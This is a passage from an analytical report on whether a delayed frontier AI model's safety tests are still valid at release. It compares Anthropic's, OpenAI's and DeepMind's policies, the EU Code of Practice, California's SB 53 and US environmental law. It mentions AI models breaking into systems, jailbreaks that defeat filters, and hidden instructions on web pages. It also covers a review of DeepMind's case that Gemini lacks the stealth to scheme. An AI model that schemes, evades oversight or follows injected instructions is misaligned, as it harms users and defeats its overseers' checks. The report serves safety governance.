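2. The new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent that the agency hasn't already considered.

The agency must take a "hard look" at the information to find out whether the second condition holds, even if it then decides against a supplement. The Court told judges not to defer automatically to an agency's wish to close the matter, and to check that the agency had reasoned about whether the information was significant.

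The Court upheld the Corps's decision not to write a second supplement because the Corps had examined the new information. It wrote a short information report in January 1986 and hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the study behind the memo. The biologists had estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would reduce the survival of young salmon by 60 to 80 percent. State scientists later lowered this to 30 to 40 percent. The Corps also found that the dam would warm the river by at most 0.6 degrees, and noticeably only in July, August and December. The Court had little doubt that the Corps would have needed a second supplement if everything in the two documents had been new and accurate.

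In the running example, this reasoning would require the developer to look at all the important news since March but reassess only what could change the September decision. The new jailbreak would call for reassessment if it makes misuse much easier than was assumed at sign-off, but an article about a jailbreak that the March testers had already tried would not.

US transport agencies routinely make a brief check before deciding whether a project needs a new environmental study. The Federal Transit Administration's *Supplementations and Re-evaluations* calls for further review if a project changes, if relevant new information appears, or if the project "sits idle for three years or more". Under the Federal Highway Administration's *NEPA Re-Evaluation Joint Guidance* (2019), the agency first decides whether the old study is still valid, and only then whether it needs a supplement. If nothing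 substantial has changed, a checklist or an email can be enough. A complex or controversial project may need field visits and new studies. In 2023, Congress added a similar rule to the U.S. Code, *Programmatic environmental document*, for studies that cover a whole programme of projects. An agency may rely on such a study for five years unless substantial new circumstances arise, and after that it must re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions.

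Shorter checks also reduce the chance that another serious change arrives before the check is finished. At the illustrative rate of 0.1 serious changes a month, the chance is 9.5 percent during a month-long repeat of the assessment. The developer can follow the repeat with a week of screening, which lowers the chance to about 2.3 percent, and then review the news on the last day before release, which lowers it to about 0.3 percent. The chance never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too small to justify waiting longer.

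The comparison with the dam has limits. NEPA only requires agencies to study harm, so the Corps was free to build a harmful dam once it had described the damage properly. A developer that signs off on a model is judging the risk acceptable, so if it later finds a serious change, it can't just describe the change and carry on. The Corps also wrote its report only after the nonprofits had sued. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether new information is significant, with no equivalent of the judges who checked the Corps' reasoning.

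### Releases that can't be undone

The case for checking before release is stronger if the developer can't reverse the release, as when it publishes the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it gradually, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Shevlane and colleagues describe safe deployment as a gradual process like this, in which the model reaches more people as evidence of its safety builds up.

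In the model, monitoring after release reduces the loss that a check before release can avoid. If monitoring would prevent 70 percent of the harm from a hosted model, a check before release could prevent at most 30 units instead of 100. After a six-month delay, repeating the full tests would then produce a net loss of 1.9 units, while screening would still produce a net gain of 1.3. For published weights, the avoidable loss stays at 100 units, and repeating the full tests produces a net gain of 17.1. For the same model and delay, the developer should therefore screen before a hosted release and probably run the full tests before publishing weights.

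But 70 percent may be too optimistic, because someone who got usable instructions for a weapon in the first week still has them after the model is withdrawn. The developer also has to notice the misuse, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July. A staged release works best against harms that start small and leave traces, such as fraudulent messages sent in bulk, and is much weaker against a single attack that someone prepares in private.

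### A delay spent on safety work

Developers sometimes postpone a release to make the model safer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was holding back its latest frontier model for six weeks to build new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development.

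A delay of this kind should make the model safer, but it still calls for a new assessment because the developer has changed the safeguards and knows that the release will differ from what the testers saw. This is true even though the outside world has had little time to change. In the simple model, at 0.1 a month, the chance of a serious change during six weeks is about 13 percent. New protections can fail, interfere with old ones or make the model worse in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and getting it to persist when a task becomes difficult. A developer that tests only whether the model now stays in scope could miss that it has started to give up on legitimate security work.

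The reason for the delay also matters. If a company postponed because it wasn't yet satisfied that the model was safe, it may never have approved the release, so it would have no earlier approval to reuse. If it had approved the release and then postponed because of new doubts, those doubts already count as relevant information, and it should repeat at least the tests they concern. In either case, it should decide at the start of the delay which results would satisfy it. Otherwise, after six weeks of work and with customers waiting, it may be tempted to treat the work itself as proof that the model is safe enough.

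## Time limits and triggers in current rules

If a developer decides when to check a postponed model, it can put the check off until too close to the launch. A rule written in advance can prevent this with a validity period or a trigger. A validity period is how long people may rely on an assessment before the developer must renew it. A trigger is an event or change that requires reassessment, no matter how recent the tests are. In the running example, a four-month validity period would end on 1 July even if nothing had happened since the tests on 1 March. If new jailbreaks were a trigger, the developer would have to reassess the model when researchers published one in May, only about two months after the tests.

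### What each kind of rule misses

If a rule sets only a validity period for an assessment, a developer may respond to changes too late. If the period is six months and a serious change occurs at a random time in that period, the next assessment will come three months later on average. The developer also has to renew its assessment even when nothing has changed, and its staff may rush the tests to meet the deadline.

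A trigger works only if someone notices the event and accepts that it matters. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the April break-in until July, so a rule requiring reassessment after such an incident would have had no effect for three months. Gradual changes are also easy to miss. For example, token prices can fall a little every few weeks without any single cut seeming to justify reopening a sign-off.

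The two work better together. Suppose, as an illustration, that triggers catch 80 percent of serious changes immediately and a six-monthly assessment catches the rest. The average wait is then

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months

or about 18 days. With triggers alone, a fifth of serious changes would never come to light.

For a delayed model, it also matters when the validity period starts. If a model is evaluated on 1 March and released on 1 September, a six-month period that starts at evaluation ends on the day of release. If the period starts at release instead, it lasts until the following 1 March, when the tests are a year old. Under that rule, the developer can postpone release indefinitely without using up any of the validity period.

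### Anthropic's testing interval

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models both every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in training methods. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, three times the computation and a threefold gain in efficiency make a ninefold increase. The compute trigger covered bigger models, while the three-month interval was meant for better tools and fine-tuning (extra training after the main run), which could make a model more capable without much more computation.

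The policy also included a safety buffer. Tests were supposed to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Since the next tests would come after a fourfold increase, the warning should have arrived before the model reached that level.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. According to its public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026), its most recent tests had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing future tests, and clarified how to measure the interval because the old definition was ambiguous.

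Missing a testing deadline by three days is a better reason to add a short grace period than to double the interval between tests. But good tests take specialists a long time, and if one round takes six weeks, four rounds would take up nearly half the year.

The same review disclosed problems unrelated to the deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and said it couldn't yet predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. Anthropic judged that these shortcomings posed minimal risk, but they show that a company can almost meet a deadline with tests that are weaker than they should be.

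Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last assessment, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it lacked a more precise way to measure those improvements. The rule covered existing models as well as new ones, so the six-month limit would still have applied if a release was postponed.

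In the running example, the next assessment would have been due on 1 September, the day of the release. If the developer had released the model on 31 August, it could have relied on the March tests. The risk hardly differs between those two days, but any fixed time limit creates a cutoff like this, and a company can schedule a release just before it. Neither part of the rule depended on attackers or defences, so the new jailbreak in May wouldn't have triggered an earlier assessment.

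Two revisions in 2025 changed other parts of the policy. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the testing interval with Risk Reports. The change improved the policy because a report covering August would have to discuss how well the filters worked after the May jailbreak. It also weakened the time limit on testing, because the deadline now applies to the report and not to the tests in it.

Anthropic had also used triggers based on capability thresholds, but these became harder to apply reliably as its models improved. It was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. So when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, though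 it still concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

Outsiders can also check a date more easily than a judgement. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The reviewer can easily see that a report came out seven months after the last one, but would find it much harder to show that Anthropic should have called a model "significantly more capable" and published an analysis.

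### The EU Code before release

The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice has more detailed rules on reassessment. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) links to the official text, published on 10 July 2025. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but xAI signed only the safety chapter. The AI Act itself is binding, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

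The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a developer to complete a full assessment before placing a model on the market. The developer identifies the serious, large-scale risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It doesn't have to redo parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

The Code sets no maximum age for this assessment or its tests. Read literally, the developer in the running example meets the requirement because it finished its assessment in March, before the September release. But that alone would be hard to defend as a basis for the release. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may put a model on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before the release. The developer also can't know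 in September whether parts of the March assessment are still appropriate unless someone has checked.

The Code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" tests, but does not specify whether they must meet that standard when they are run or when the model is released. If the release date counts, the March hacking tests may no longer qualify, because testers discovered in June that the token budget for those tests was too small. The release-date reading fits better with the Code's guidance on interpretation, under which signatories should interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk. A developer could object that it would then never know in advance whether its tests would still count at release.

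Other duties apply throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the compute available when the model runs, who has access, or affordances, meaning what the model's tools and permissions let it do. The developer in the example could commit to running automated tests every three months until release. If it instead chose only stages of development as trigger points, a finished model awaiting release might never reach another one.

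### Stating in advance what would undo the approval

Before release, a signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Measure 7.2 requires the report to explain why the risks are acceptable and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI includes the same duty in its Frontier Governance Framework.

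For the running example, such a list might contain these invented conditions:

- An expert can get past the biological filters in less than an hour using published techniques.
- The model succeeds in more than 30 percent of hacking tests on a budget of $100 per attempt.
- A supplier with more than a tenth of the DNA market stops screening orders.
- The product lets the model send messages without a person's approval.

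Conditions like these are useful because a staff member can check them in an afternoon. A condition such as "attackers become significantly more capable" would be much less useful, because two people could look at the same news and disagree about whether it had been met. The Code doesn't require the conditions to be measurable or require anyone in particular to watch for them.

Writing the list can also make more events foreseeable. In March, the developer probably couldn't have predicted that a particular DNA supplier would stop screening in June. But if its sign-off relied on screening, it could have foreseen that weaker screening by any supplier would undermine the sign-off.

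### Grounds for an update

Measure 7.6 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to update a Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. It gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions listed in advance has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computation in use.
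3. People use the model differently or connect it to different systems.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because test results no longer predict behaviour outside the test or because test methods have greatly improved.

These examples cover most events in the running example. The browser and email access the developer added in June count as additional tools. Cheaper tokens let users buy more computation. The March token budget turned out to be too small, so the old hacking score is inaccurate. The April software patch lowered the risk, so it doesn't undermine the justification and requires no update.

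None of the five examples mentions weakened safeguards, though the Code does list less effective safeguards as a reason to review a company's whole safety framework. For a single model, the developer would have to treat the May jailbreak as a development that makes the assessment inaccurate, unless it had listed something similar in advance. The same applies to the DNA supplier. The Code's wording is broad enough to cover both, but a developer that uses the five examples as a checklist could miss them.

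The example about incidents also covers incidents involving similar models from other companies. The Code considers a model "similar" if the signatory can assume, from public or private information, that it has materially similar capabilities, tendencies and affordances. When OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other signatories with comparable models had a reason to check their own assessments.

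Once the developer has written a Model Report, it has to keep the report up to date even before the model is on the market, including during a delay. If the developer hasn't finished the report, it has to do so before release, so it can't avoid describing the risk by writing late.

The deadlines are less strict. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the updated report, and the full assessment behind it, before it makes the change available. For browser and email access, that means before 1 September. For other grounds, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of them. Suppose the developer discovers on 25 August that a new jailbreak defeats its filters. It may not be able to finish a new report in a week, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of tests. It could perhaps finish the report after the release, but only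 if it had first determined that the risk was acceptable with the jailbreak in circulation.

The regulator may also receive the evidence after the model is released. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its justification, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and any material changes to the wider risks. In the example, the AI Office might not receive the March test results until 22 September, three weeks after the release.

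### The six-month update

The Code also requires an updated Model Report at least every six months, but only for a developer's most capable models "available on the market". A postponed model isn't on the market, so this requirement doesn't apply to it, however long the delay lasts.

The Code doesn't state exactly when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run from the day the AI Office receives the first report or the latest update. If the developer provides its report on release day, the first update is due around 1 March, a year after the tests. Under the original plan, it would have been due around 1 October, seven months after the tests. If the developer has released several stronger models by September, the delayed model may not be among its most capable, and the six-month duty may never apply.

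The Code has three exceptions to the update requirement. One is for models that qualify as similarly safe to a reference model. Another applies if the developer will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month, which saves it from writing a report on a model about to be replaced. But if the developer skips the update and then postpones the new model, the older one stays in use with an old report. The exception should then no longer apply, though the Code doesn't set a new date for the missed update.

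The third exception, which matters most for an unchanged model, lets a developer skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. A large fall in token prices may end this exception, because it can lead users to run the model with more computation, which the Code elsewhere counts as such a change. A DNA supplier that stops screening probably doesn't end it. The Code lists the vulnerability of the surrounding environment as a source of risk, but this isn't something the model itself can do.

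This exception undermines the main purpose of a validity period, which is to catch changes that nobody has noticed. The developer can skip the periodic check because the model is the same, even if attackers and defences have changed. Signatories must monitor their models after release, so they may discover outside changes that way. Before release, they have neither that monitoring nor a six-month deadline, so it matters more that they look for changes themselves.

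### A margin for later changes

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, so that they allow for changes before they happen. The margin must take into account possible improvements in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people may get around or switch off. Signatories must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

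The right margin depends on how long the assessment has to last, so a delay can use up the margin. In the earlier hacking example, the danger level is 30 percent, the March score was 22 percent, and the score rises 5 points each time token prices halve. We assume here that prices halve every six months.

| Plan | Time from tests to first six-month update | Expected gain | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
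| Release on 1 April | 7 months | 5.8 points | 27.8% |
| Release on 1 September | 12 months | 10 points | 32% |

The 8-point margin was enough for the original plan. After the delay, the model would cross the dangerous level before its first scheduled update, even though its weights and March score were the same. A developer that postpones a release should therefore recalculate the margin on the day it decides to wait. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula, so the developer is not required to do this calculation.

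The Code can also reduce what the margin has to cover, because it requires tests to match the way people are expected to use the model, including any connections to other systems that the developer has planned or considered. If the product team was already considering the browser in March, the developer should have tested the model with one then instead of relying on a margin.

### Whether six months is an arbitrary number

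In the EU consultation, industry objected that fixed six-month reporting isn't based on risk. It would set the same deadline for a model that can barely help with any serious harm and one close to a dangerous threshold. A hacking score also probably goes out of date faster than a medical advice score, so a single interval is likely to be too long for hacking or too short for medical advice.

The Code doesn't require signatories to repeat every test twice a year, though this is a good argument against doing so. A signatory can reuse whatever is still appropriate, and it doesn't have to make the periodic update if the relevant properties of the model haven't changed. It mostly has to check whether anything relevant has changed and record the result.

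If each company reports only when it thinks the risk has changed, it may miss a change or choose not to report it. A fixed date protects against both. It would make sense to vary the date by threat, with perhaps three months for hacking and a year for risks that change more slowly, as long as the company sets those dates before it sees the results.

Rules on testing can also go out of date. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting recommend reviewing it regularly, for instance every two years. They would allow emergency updates only in very rare cases. This combines scheduled reviews with a trigger for unscheduled ones, as a good rule for reassessing models does.

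### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two US states

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies mainly on triggers. It applies to new frontier models, and again to an existing model if OpenAI changes the deployment conditions so much that the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. In the running example, browser and email access would probably count. OpenAI would make all three changes itself, so the examples offer little guidance on what to do after an outsider's jailbreak.

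Google DeepMind began with more precise intervals and later dropped them. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the September 2025 version, it said it would test its most powerful models "regularly". It sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level, so that tests should flag a model before it can become dangerous between rounds, and it may test more often if progress speeds up. This is sensible, but outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue without a specific interval.

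California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and they must review their general safety frameworks at least once a year. The law sets no maximum age for the tests behind a report, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break that rule if it published its March results in September as if they were current, while knowing that a new jailbreak had defeated its filters.

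SB 53 is unusual in covering models that only a company's staff can use. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In the running example, if employees used the model from April to August, a summary could come due during the delay. But it would cover sabotage or loss of control inside the company, so it would not update the March evidence about misuse by the public.

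New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it wouldn't apply to a release in September 2026. The state amended the act in 2026 to bring it much closer to California's law.

### A rule for projects that sit idle

A US regulation on highways and public transport, 23 CFR 771.129, treats a delay itself as a reason to re-evaluate, which none of these AI rules does. If a project's sponsor hasn't taken major steps, such as buying much of the land, within three years of the final environmental study or the last major approval, the sponsor must evaluate in writing whether the study is still valid. The agency can't grant further approvals until it has this evaluation. The Department of Transportation began revising its environmental rules in 2025, so the wording may have changed since.

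The highway rule's three-year period runs while the project is waiting, whereas the EU's six months start only once a model is on the market. The rule also links the check to the next approval, which the agency can still refuse. Even within the three years, the sponsor must consult the agency to establish whether the study is still valid before requesting a major approval.

Three years would be far too long for AI. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the best models would be able to complete tasks 512 times as long after three years. A period of two or three months would fit better, at least for hacking.

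### The running example under each rule

The table applies each rule to the model tested on 1 March and released on 1 September 2026. The middle column covers the case where nothing relevant changed during the delay. The last column adds the new tools, the jailbreak and the other events from April to July.

| Rule | If nothing relevant changed | With the events of April to July |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | New tests due on 1 June and 1 September | Same dates |
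| Anthropic's 2024 policy | New tests due on 1 September | Same date |
| Anthropic's current policy | No new tests required because of age; the next Risk Report covers the model | The report must also describe current safeguards and how well they work |
| EU Code of Practice | The March assessment can be reused | Assessment of the new tools before release; other updates within a reasonable time; no release unless the risk is acceptable |
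| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No new assessment | Probably a new assessment because of the browser and email |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 framework | "Regular" tests without a fixed date | Possibly more frequent tests |
| California's SB 53 | A report at release, with no limit on the age of the tests | The same report, which must not be misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
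| US highway rule, by analogy | Consultation on whether the March assessment is still valid | Consultation, and a new study if the changes are significant |

Only Anthropic's two older policies would have required new tests just because time had passed, and the company has since replaced both. A developer could restore such a limit without waiting for a regulator by adding a trigger point to its framework under the EU Code. Any model still unreleased three months after its tests would then need a written re-evaluation before release. In the running example, the developer would have had to re-evaluate the model on 1 June, soon after the jailbreak appeared. If the check were repeated every three months until release, the next would fall on 1 September, when the developer would also know about the browser, the cheaper tokens and the DNA supplier.

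## Deciding which parts to repeat

If the developer in the running example reviews its assumptions in August, it will find that several no longer hold and will have to choose which of the March tests to run again. The EU Code allows partial reassessment, which means repeating only the parts of an assessment that a change could have made wrong and keeping the rest. This saves testers' time, but it works only if the developer knows which evidence each part of its judgement depended on.

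### From one change to a list of tests

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the claims that together justified the sign-off.
2. Link each claim to its evidence, and to the assumptions that must hold for the evidence to support it.
3. Mark every assumption that the change has touched.
4. Repeat the tests that relied on the marked assumptions, using the configuration planned for release.
5. Reconsider the overall conclusion with the new and old results together.

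Software engineers already do something similar with safety arguments for other systems. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that marks each element of an argument as "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". For a model release, a claim marked "reuse" could stay with its existing evidence, one marked "recheck" would need fresh evidence, and one marked "revise" would need rewriting.

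Suppose the only change during the delay was that the developer gave its model a browser in June. The table shows an invented, much shortened version of the argument behind the 20 March sign-off.

| Claim | Evidence from March | Assumption | After the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds in less than 30 percent of hacking tests | It succeeded in 22 percent | Users have the same tools as the testers | Recheck |
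| The model gives novices little help with biological weapons | Low scores on laboratory tasks | The model can't look up what its training data left out | Recheck |
| Safeguards stop at least 90 percent of harmful hacking requests | They stopped 95 percent | The model has no tools when it answers | Recheck |
| The model can act only inside a closed workspace | A review of its permissions | It has no internet connection | Revise |
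| Thieves would find it hard to steal the weights | A security audit | The product's tools run on separate servers | Reuse |
| Dangerous DNA is hard to buy | A survey of suppliers | Suppliers go on screening orders | Reuse |

The claim about the closed workspace is now false, so the developer has to replace it with a claim about how the model behaves on the open internet. The tests for the new claim should include web pages with hidden instructions. For the three claims marked "recheck", the developer can run the March tests again with the browser on. Those tests should include harmful requests unrelated to the web, because merely having a tool available can weaken a model's refusals. In the biology test, the comparison group should also have a browser. Otherwise the testers would credit the model with help that novices could have found for themselves.

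Now suppose the new results come in. The model succeeds in 27 percent of hacking tests, and the safeguards stop 91 percent of harmful hacking requests. Both figures are still within their limits. But an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and then succeed. If the requests that get through are as likely to succeed as any others, the chance of both was

0.05 × 0.22 = 1.1 percent

in March and is now

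0.09 × 0.27 ≈ 2.4 percent

The risk from each harmful request has more than doubled, but a developer that skipped the fifth step would miss this because each claim passes on its own.

When a change affects more claims than testers can recheck before release, they must decide which to recheck first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each claim in advance with the effort needed to produce its evidence again. After a change, engineers rank the reopened claims by that effort and by their importance to safety, and record whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Automated tools can then recheck the claims that need little effort while people work on the complex or high-stakes ones. In the example, the hacking tests might run overnight, while the biology test could take specialists weeks. The developer should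 therefore book the specialists in June, when it decides to add the browser.

### Scope and duration

All this is much easier if the developer wrote down in March what its argument covered. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend that developers do so in a safety case, which they divide into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An objective might be that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, and it should include:

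- a detailed description of the system, its safeguards and its intended deployment
- the changes that the safety case covers, and those that require an updated one
- any other limits, such as a validity period of two years or an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks

A developer can prevent some disputes by listing in advance which changes its safety case covers. The developer in the example could have decided in March that its safety case covered new reference documents but not tools that reach the internet. The product team would then have known, before building the browser, that the browser would need new tests. Without such a list, the team could argue in June that the browser was only a minor feature.

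Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a widely available model includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding. Once the model's improvement exceeds the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. How long the safety case lasts therefore depends on what the model can do, and a much better scaffold could make a new one necessary after two months. If improvement goes as expected, a model tested on 1 March and released on 1 September will have used half of the buffer by its release.

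Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some engineers think they create false confidence, though most practitioners consider them effective. Frontier models are especially difficult because people use them for almost anything. Their safety cases need a broad scope, and the broader the scope, the more changes will affect some part of the case.

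*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests how to find the parts of a safety case affected by a change. In STPA, a method from systems engineering, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the ways attempts to control the system could go wrong. The paper builds each claim in the safety case from an item in this analysis. If the system changes, or an incident disproves an assumption, the analysts update the item and revise the claims linked to it.

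### Keeping a safety case up to date

Buhl and colleagues want developers to start the safety case during development and keep updating it after release, at regular intervals or after events such as a new jailbreak. They also want checks on whether safeguards perform as well in use as developers claimed in the safety case.

Other researchers have proposed automating part of this work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Cârlan and colleagues for "dynamic" safety cases, which link claims to live measurements called Safety Performance Indicators. For example, a developer that claims its filters stop 95 percent of harmful requests could measure the actual rate every day and re-examine the claim if the rate fell below 90 percent.

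Lee and colleagues add a pattern for systems that keep changing, including through new tools. To support the claim that the system "remains acceptably safe" after an update, the developer has to show that it followed a formal procedure for making changes, that the new version isn't significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that the indicators have stayed within limits it set beforehand. It also has to keep a record of who approved the updated safety case.

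Before release, the developer can't measure how its safeguards perform in public use, but it can track outside conditions such as the price of 50 million tokens, the hours an expert needs to defeat the same filters on its older models, and the share of DNA suppliers that screen orders. These indicators would have shown three of the events in the running example, but they only measure things that someone thought of in advance.

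Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers who object that AI safety cases focus on the point of deployment, think current practice leaves out much of what would make such updates useful. In other safety-critical industries, engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of every known hazard and the work needed to reduce it, and they record why they made particular design decisions. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Established standards also give engineers specific safety requirements, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

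A record of design decisions would help in assessing the browser. Suppose the developer removed dangerous biology papers from the training data because it didn't trust refusals alone to keep the model from sharing that knowledge. If the hazard log records this reason, whoever assesses the browser in June can see that web access partly undoes the earlier decision. The test scores alone wouldn't show this, because a low score in March could mean either that the model was incapable or that it only lacked the information.

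The critique applies better to what companies do than to everything researchers have proposed. Feakins and colleagues accept that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and that developers already publish much of the information needed for a hazard log in system cards and test reports. They also doubt that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries would work on such unpredictable systems.

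### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to reassess an argument with vague limits. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

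The six outside reviewers first read the safety case separately, to avoid influencing one another. They then examined it using Assurance 2.0, a method of looking for any credible doubt that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how they modelled the system, made their own list of routes to severe harm, weighed DeepMind's evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases" against relying on it.

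The reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Two software failures caused large losses even though nobody was hiding anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital produced 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost it more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure is above it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

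DeepMind limited its conclusion to Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that it hadn't tied this limit to anything measurable. They were especially concerned because the abilities that would undermine the safety case also make a better product. A model that understands its situation is a more useful agent, and one that understands what people believe is better at conversation, so DeepMind was probably working to improve the abilities that its argument relied on Gemini lacking. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to justify the four-month period and state what observed behaviour would invalidate the safety case. They recommended limits based on the model version, the deployment context and capability thresholds.

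This reason is weaker for a postponed model with frozen weights, since nobody is training it further. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and supporting software, and that complaint matters more here. If the safety case in the running example were equally unclear, nobody could tell whether it covered the June browser.

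The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and worked mainly from published documents. They judged the safety case as if it were meant to justify deployment, though it may only have been research. Some of the gaps they found may therefore be in DeepMind's publications rather than its work. Either way, an outsider couldn't use the published version to decide which tests to repeat.

### Why a repeated test can mislead

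When testers repeat a test, the score may change by chance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that one snapshot of the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026), a newer snapshot succeeded in 6 of 10, so the success rate seems to have doubled.

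Fisher's exact test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Together, the two snapshots had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If we assigned those successes at random to two groups of ten attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37 percent of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.37). Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if this figure is below 5 percent.

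The snapshots may still have differed in capability. If the true success rate had risen from 30 to 60 percent, ten attempts with each snapshot would produce a statistically significant result only about 12 percent of the time. Testers would need about 42 attempts per snapshot for an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise by the standard approximation, and closer to 50 with Fisher's stricter test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so the 84 attempts across both snapshots could use 8.4 billion tokens.

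Other evidence suggests the improvement was real. The newer snapshot completed Cooling Tower, the simulated network where the first had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic's partners received an "April" version of Mythos Preview that was much stronger than an early internal one, and some benchmark results came from the early version. Testers can also learn more from each attempt by counting the steps completed. The first snapshot averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, so its seven failures were not all alike.

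Small samples make it risky to treat two models as comparable. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but that score is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

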